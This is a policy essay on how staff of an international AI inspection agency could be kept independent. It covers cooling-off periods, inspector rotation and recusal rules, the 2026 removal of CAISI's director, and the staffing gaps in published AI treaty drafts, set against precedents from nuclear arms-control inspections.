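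The agency would also struggle to enforce a ban once staff have left. American officials who break their one-year rule face fines and up to five years in prison, but an international agency has no courts or prisons. It could instead ask member states to make labs liable. A lab that could lose its licence to train large models for hiring an inspector too early would have a strong reason to check when she left the agency.

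Cooling-off periods cost inspectors less if the agency pays them while they wait. Suppose it has 40 inspectors who earn $200,000 a year and stay for five years, so eight leave each year. Paying those eight for a year would cost $1.6 million annually, a fifth of the inspectors' payroll. A two-year period would double that. One year is probably enough for most inspectors, because the agency could change its methods in that time and a longer absence from frontier work would leave their skills out of date. The head of inspections, who knows everyone's methods and has influence over every lab, should wait longer.

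### Rotating inspectors who work inside labs

An inspector can become too sympathetic to a company without wanting a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants, where they see the same managers every day and usually live nearby. The NRC has long limited their stay at one plant, normally to seven years, to protect their independence.

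AI labs may soon have resident inspectors of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier labs. The evaluators would share offices with people of similar age, training and interests, and some would already have friends there. They could therefore become familiar with lab staff much faster than inspectors do with staff at a power plant.

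A seven-year posting would be far too long in an industry where a model can become obsolete within a year. But a new evaluator will not know where a lab keeps its test results or which engineers answer questions candidly. With two-year postings, the agency could place two evaluators in each lab and replace one every year, so each newcomer would work for a year beside someone who already knew the lab.

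Rotation can also spread one lab's methods to another, which is less of a problem for the NRC. An evaluator who moves straight between labs arrives knowing a rival's latest methods. Even if she is honest, she may reveal something by asking an unusually well-informed question. The agency could bring her back to headquarters for six months between postings, so that some of what she knows goes out of date. With only four or five labs, the agency would also run out of new places to send her within about ten years.

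### Forty inspectors from four labs

There is much less evidence on rules about past employers. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers hired from private firms and the rest. This result gives little support for a ban on industry recruits, but the sample is too small to show that such recruits are never biased.

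Suppose an agency has 40 inspectors, ten from each of four labs. It could bar them from cases about their former employer, either permanently or for their first two years. It could also refuse to hire anyone from a lab. The table shows how many inspectors each rule would leave available, assuming five-year terms and a steady flow of recruits from all four labs.

| Rule | Available for a case about one lab | Available for a decision affecting all four labs |
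| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 40 | 40 |
| Permanent recusal from a former employer's cases | 30 | None |
| Recusal for the first two years | 36 | 24 |
| Ban on hiring former lab staff | None | None |

The agency can recuse staff from a former employer's cases because the 30 people who remain can still handle any single inspection. The ten recused staff know that lab best, but they could explain its systems to the inspection team in writing without helping to decide the result. The team might also treat the lab too harshly, since everyone on the team would come from a competitor.

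As with shareholdings, permanent recusal does not work when the agency sets rules for the whole industry. Recusal for only the first two years leaves 24 people who can take part, which is enough. These numbers also depend on the agency having recruits from many labs.

### Who works at national AI institutes

Governments have already hired from AI companies to staff their own AI institutes. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute to lead its research. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute.

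People have moved in the other direction too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 after about a year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Fortune (2026). There is no sign that she favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI, its main rival, got a similar agreement. But under a version of the UN's procurement rule, she would have had to wait a year before taking the job.

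The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also has close ties to its government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, took a post there. These ties may help the institute influence policy, but would make it a less neutral source of staff for an international agency.

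The British institute seems to be better at its work than its American counterpart. Transformer reports that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Staffing explains only part of the difference, since the American centre has about an eighth of the British institute's funding.

### The removal of Collin Burns

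In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the American centre, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic, held the post for four days.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

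The Commerce Department gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026). It said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it decided to "move in a different direction" and chose someone else. It did not mention Anthropic as a reason.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a research nonprofit, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. Commerce told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks (Axios' *Scoop*). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce in a letter to justify both departures. He wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on hostility to Burns's former employer (House Select Committee on the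 CCP Democrats, 2026).

The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people saw this as a chance for the centre to gain influence and money, but critics feared politicians would alter or suppress its findings.

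### When a rule about past employers becomes a political filter

There was a good non-political argument against appointing Burns. The head of a testing centre decides what it tests and publishes, so they can't easily stand aside from one lab's cases. A rule against leading the centre within two years of working for any frontier lab would have excluded him fairly.

Neither account of Burns's removal describes such a rule. The reported reason concerned only Anthropic, although Burns had also worked for OpenAI. The department did not mention a conflict of interest in its explanation. If the Post's account is right, officials objected to him because of the government's quarrel with Anthropic, not because he might favour the company when testing models.

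The company's standing then changed within months. On 1 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). Two days later, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was standing by its ban. One department might therefore have accepted an Anthropic researcher in the same week that another rejected them, even though the researcher's conflict of interest was the same.

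A lab's hiring can also affect how a government sees its staff. Fortune suggests that Anthropic's recruitment of several Biden administration officials may have worsened its relations with the Trump administration. An international agency would have to deal with many governments that hold similar grudges, and some would object to hiring anyone from a Chinese lab or anyone from an American one.

An agency can guard against governments using its rule on past jobs at AI companies to block candidates they dislike. It should publish the rule before it advertises a job and apply it equally to every lab. The rule should say which duties it covers and when a past job stops counting. If the agency rejects a candidate, it should say which part of the rule the candidate failed and let an independent panel review the decision. A government could still lobby against a candidate in private, but it would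 have to find a reason that also applied to candidates it liked.

Even if it applied equally to all labs, a five-year ban on recruiting their staff would exclude far more people from American companies than from Chinese ones, because American companies employ most of the known frontier researchers. States that wanted less American influence could support the ban as a measure against conflicts of interest, and so could a government that wanted the agency to have too few experts to carry out inspections.

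## What do published designs for an AI agency say about its staff?

The most detailed published treaty drafts for an AI agency specify how many chips a company may connect and how many hours a state has to admit inspectors. They contain no loyalty clause, no rules on staff who own shares or are on loan from other employers, and no limits on the jobs staff may take after they leave. Their drafters wanted to show how governments could stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), and staff rules were not a priority. But the drafts set out who inspects, who sees the results and who can remove the agency's head, which would affect how independent the staff could be.

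Two of the drafts come from MIRI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other, by Scher and colleagues, shares much of its wording but puts the United States and China in charge. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban large training runs first and create an agency later.

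| Subject | *A Tentative Draft* | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty clause | None | None, and some inspectors openly represent the United States or China | Left to later talks |
| Secondment | No rules, though each member supplies a representative to one division | No rules, though the United States and China supply auditors | Left to later talks |
| Conflicts of interest | No rules | No rules | Left to later talks |
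| Later employment | No limits, though the agency may track where former AI researchers work | No limits, though the agency may track where former AI researchers work | Left to later talks |
| Intelligence | Members may send it; the agency keeps declared training runs secret unless it finds a violation | Members may send it; the agency passes everything it has to the United States and China | Members share information about AI development |

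In a footnote, both MIRI drafts quote only the part of Article VII of the IAEA Statute that forbids staff to disclose secrets. An ellipsis replaces the preceding ban on taking instructions from outside the agency. Scher and colleagues cite the article to show that a duty of secrecy has not stopped the IAEA from publishing detailed reports, so they didn't need the rest.

Most of these gaps are understandable. *A Tentative Draft* warns at the start that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and both drafts leave many details to annexes. The IAEA also put its rules on gifts, contracts and dismissal in separate staff regulations. The missing loyalty clause is more serious. Such a clause would forbid inspectors to take orders from their governments and forbid governments to give them. Staff regulations could cover the first rule, but the second binds states and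 so has to be in a treaty.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

*A Tentative Draft* would create an International Superintelligence Agency structured much like the OPCW. All members would meet in a conference, a council of 15 would supervise the work, and a Director-General would run the technical secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always sit on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms.

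The council would appoint the Director-General for four years, with one possible renewal, and could recall her by a two-thirds vote. If every council member voted, ten governments could remove her. The draft sets no grounds for removal and gives her no hearing. José Bustani lacked the same protections when the OPCW's members dismissed him in 2002. She would also have more power than he did, because she could change the limits on training runs immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. A Director-General who hoped for a second term might hesitate to do this just before a council member's lab began a large run.

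The draft's rules for surprise visits are more careful. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and a majority of the council would have to approve it. The host state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The inspectors would be agency officials accepted by both the host state and the requesting state, and the agency would keep lists of those approved.

This approval rule usefully lets the inspected state keep out someone it believes to be a spy, and the requesting state keep out someone it considers too soft. But the draft doesn't limit the number of objections or require reasons for them. If the agency had 100 inspectors and each state rejected 40, the team might have to come from as few as 20 people. The agency could reduce the damage by closing the lists at the start of each year. A state would then have to object before it knew which site the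 agency would visit and which specialist it most needed to keep away.

The draft also puts government delegates inside the secretariat. Each member would supply a representative to the Research Controls division, which would decide what AI research to ban and what to allow under monitoring. With 100 members, the division would have 100 people whose job was to represent their governments, so a loyalty clause would make no sense for them. Governments should have a say in what research they ban, and the council already gives them one. The representatives could instead form an advisory committee and let the agency's own employees classify the research.

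Another weak point is the agency's 30-day deadline for reviewing medium-sized training runs. A company would send the agency its code and could start the run if it got no response in time. The agency could take more time, but it would have to ask for it. A reviewer who wanted to help a lab could let the deadline pass instead of writing a false report. Requiring a named official to sign every approval would at least leave a record.

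Some of the draft's other rules would help. Agency staff would see a lab's data only under supervision, and a log would record what they opened. The agency would tell members about a declared training run only if it found a violation, which is close to UNMOVIC's one-way rule for intelligence.

Both MIRI drafts would also cancel any secrecy or non-disparagement agreement that stopped someone from reporting a treaty violation or an activity that could lead to human extinction. This protection might not cover an inspector who suspected a colleague of giving a lab's secrets to an intelligence service, because neither draft makes that a violation.

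### American and Chinese inspectors

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first be the agency's only funders and the only members of the council that runs it. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto a decision by the agency's technical body. One country could therefore not recall the Director-General on its own, but it could refuse her a second term.

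The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) would have to attend in person and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and they could not take any data away. Either country's inspector could refuse approval or demand changes.

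Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week, so many university groups and small companies in dozens of countries would need both inspectors. If they planned 2,000 such runs a year and each took an inspector five working days, including travel, each country would need 50 people who can read training code, assuming 200 working days a year.

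A larger company with 10,000 H100s in a data centre could finish the biggest permitted run in little more than a day. If one of the two inspectors took three weeks to arrive, the company would spend far longer waiting than training. As with William Hinton's clearance, a long delay could do as much harm as a refusal.

The two countries would also supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations, including those that used to do AI research. The auditors would interview researchers, though a researcher's home state could send an observer. *A Tentative Draft* gives the auditing and interviewing to the agency's own staff.

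Under the treaty, the agency would give the United States and China all the information it received or generated, unfiltered. This conflicts with its duty under the same treaty to protect whistleblowers' identities. If a Chinese engineer told the agency about a hidden data centre, the agency would have to keep her name secret and also pass everything it knew to China. The treaty doesn't specify which duty comes first. Reporting anonymously might not protect her if few people knew about the site.

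Scher and colleagues rely on the two governments for good reasons. They expect both to insist on checking each other with their own people and analysis, whatever an agency tells them. Sending the same data to both also avoids repeating what happened at UNSCOM, where only the Americans processed the intercepts.

Another reason to use national inspectors is that a new agency could not hire and train its own quickly enough. The plan calls for monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 chips from the day the treaty takes effect, and every cluster of more than 1,000 within ten days.

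### How a ban would change recruitment

Miotti's treaty sets no rules for staff because it doesn't create an agency. It would commit states to negotiate in good faith on an international agency and on a protocol for "independent evaluators". The treaty doesn't define independence, so negotiators would have to decide whether the evaluators must be independent of companies, governments or both.

The treaty does list the future agency's tasks, and two of them conflict. The agency would research how to control very powerful AI, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Its researchers would therefore help judge whether their own work was good enough, and if they decided it was, they could build the most powerful AI in the world. They could have this conflict of interest without owning any shares. The agency would need a separate staff,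 under a separate head, to decide whether to lift the ban.

All three treaties would stop the most advanced training, which would make it easier for an AI agency to hire. Scher and colleagues accept that some experts might lose their jobs, and point to a centre that governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI agency could recruit laid-off researchers who would not have accepted its salaries during a boom.

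But these recruits would gain if the ban ended. Suppose an inspector's shares in a lab were worth $4 million before the treaty and $1 million after it. If she expected the price to recover fully once governments lifted the ban, she would expect to gain $3 million from that decision. She might also hope to return to her old career. A hopeful report on safety research would help her with both, so the rule that inspectors must sell their shares would matter as much under a ban as without one.

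Both MIRI drafts would let the agency track the jobs of people who used to do research that is now restricted, a group that would include many of its own inspectors. An agency with a cooling-off rule could use this tracking to find out who had broken the rule, though neither draft uses it to limit where staff go next.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in that city. The United States did not sign. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

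Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed soon afterwards at a ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to the Chinese news site Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

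The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The summary does not mention staff. An organisation can be legally independent even if a government pays or directs many of its staff.

WAICO needs strict staff rules less than an inspectorate would. The spokesman said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. A trainer who teaches officials in Togo to use AI has few secrets to pass on and no power over a lab. But she could steer the officials towards a particular company's models, so the organisation should at least ask her whether she owns shares in an AI company.

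If members later asked WAICO to write safety standards or test models, its location would matter more because China would control foreign staff's visas. China also has more frontier researchers than any other country known to have joined, so a secretariat that hired on competence alone would probably be heavily Chinese. The members are still setting up the organisation, so they could adopt staff rules before hiring many people.

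### How national inspectors worked under nuclear treaties

The United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear weapons for decades without an international agency. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, each side sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. The inspectors openly worked for their own government, reported to it, and were not asked to be impartial.

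Each government gave the other a list of its inspectors in advance, and the other could object to names on it. Escorts from the host country accompanied the inspectors. The treaty also limited what they could examine. As Scher and colleagues recount, inspectors stationed outside a former missile factory could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. These limits allowed the host to work on the assumption that inspectors would tell their intelligence services everything they saw.

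The United States and the Soviet Union had the same inspection rights. Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a factory in Utah and American inspectors outside one in Votkinsk, so each government knew that if it harassed the other's inspectors, its own might get the same treatment. New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Under the 1991 START I treaty, each side also gave the other nearly all the measurements that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read them.

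Reciprocity also made the system fragile. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States. Inspections never restarted, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An international agency would have had a better chance of continuing inspections, because it could have sent inspectors from countries that were not involved in the dispute.

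AI inspectors would also have to make judgment calls, which missile inspectors rarely did. Two hostile inspectors can agree that a truck weighs 30 tonnes, but they may disagree about whether a piece of training code uses an approved method or a slightly improved version of it. Escorts can stop an inspector from opening a door, but not from remembering a clever idea in code she has a right to read.

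### Khrushchev's three-headed plan

The UN had an earlier dispute over whether anyone could do such work impartially. In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to agree before acting. He was angry about how the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, was running the UN's operation in the Congo. The next year he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

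Khrushchev wanted a veto over the UN's staff, and his complaint had some basis, since Westerners held many of the senior posts. The US government later took a similar view of American staff in Hinton's case.

Hammarskjöld replied in May 1961 in a lecture at Oxford, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He agreed that officials have sympathies and ideals of their own, but argued that the UN could ask them to recognize their leanings and keep those from influencing their work, as judges have to do. If an official who respected the law and the truth came into conflict with a government, he considered that a sign of neutrality.

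Hammarskjöld's argument is partly convincing, since most people accept that judges can be fair while holding views of their own. But judges work in public, give reasons and face appeals, unlike an inspector who decides in private to skip a data centre. His standard therefore suits an AI agency only if somebody can review its inspectors' decisions, including decisions not to act.

The UN never adopted the three-headed plan. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, and the members then agreed on a single successor, U Thant of Burma.

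The council proposed by Scher and colleagues is somewhat like Khrushchev's plan, with two heads. If the United States and China disagree about a change, the old rule stays in force. That would weaken limits on training, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If progress continued at that pace despite the ban on research, then after a two-year deadlock companies could stay within the limit and build models that would have needed about nine times as much computing at the start. The Director-General could tighten the limit for 30 days, but either country could then let the change lapse.

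### Would American and Chinese inspectors be enough?

The United States and China could probably rely on their own inspectors to check each other. American inspectors in Chinese data centres would have every reason to look hard, as would Chinese inspectors in American ones. These inspectors would be openly loyal to their own governments, so neither side would have to wonder about hidden loyalties. An international inspector's oath might not reassure either country, particularly after Iran's accusations against the IAEA.

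Paired inspectors can also catch each other's mistakes. If each would miss 20% of violations and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. But pairing also leads to more wrongful refusals. If each would wrongly refuse 10% of honest training runs, again with unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would refuse 19%. The rate might be higher for inspectors from rival countries, since each could delay the other country's companies and claim to be acting out of caution.

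The pair would be less useful if both inspectors shared a bias, and influence from companies could easily produce one. If both had come from frontier labs and hoped to return, both might be inclined to accept a lab's explanation for an odd piece of code. Their mistakes would then overlap, and the pair might miss nearly 20% of violations instead of 4%. American and Chinese labs compete, but all would benefit from a looser list of approved methods.

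The treaty by Scher and colleagues would not stop a government from sending, as its national inspector, an engineer who is on leave from a lab and still owns shares in it. The agency could not apply its rules to her, because she would not work for it. The treaty would have to require each country to apply those rules to the inspectors it sends. It could also let the United States and China object to each other's inspectors if they owned shares in a lab or had a job waiting at one. Each government would have a good reason to look into the finances of the other's inspectors, so this rule might be easier to enforce than most.

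Other countries would have less reason to be satisfied. Suppose a French lab plans a training run. An American and a Chinese inspector would read its code, and either could stop the run, but France could not send anyone to read American or Chinese code unless it joined the council. The American inspector might hold up a run in a country friendly with China until her Chinese counterpart approved one in a country friendly with the United States. France and the public might also suspect that the two inspectors had agreed to be lenient with each other's labs, and neither would have an inspector of its own to check.

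The two models can be combined. The United States and China could inspect each other with national teams, as they would probably insist, while the agency's own staff inspected everyone else. An agency employee from a country without a frontier lab could accompany each national team and write a separate report for the other members. She would need a loyalty clause and rules on owning shares and taking later jobs because, unlike the national inspectors, she would be useful only if people believed she was impartial. If she could report on a training run but not block it, the United States and China would have less reason to keep her out.
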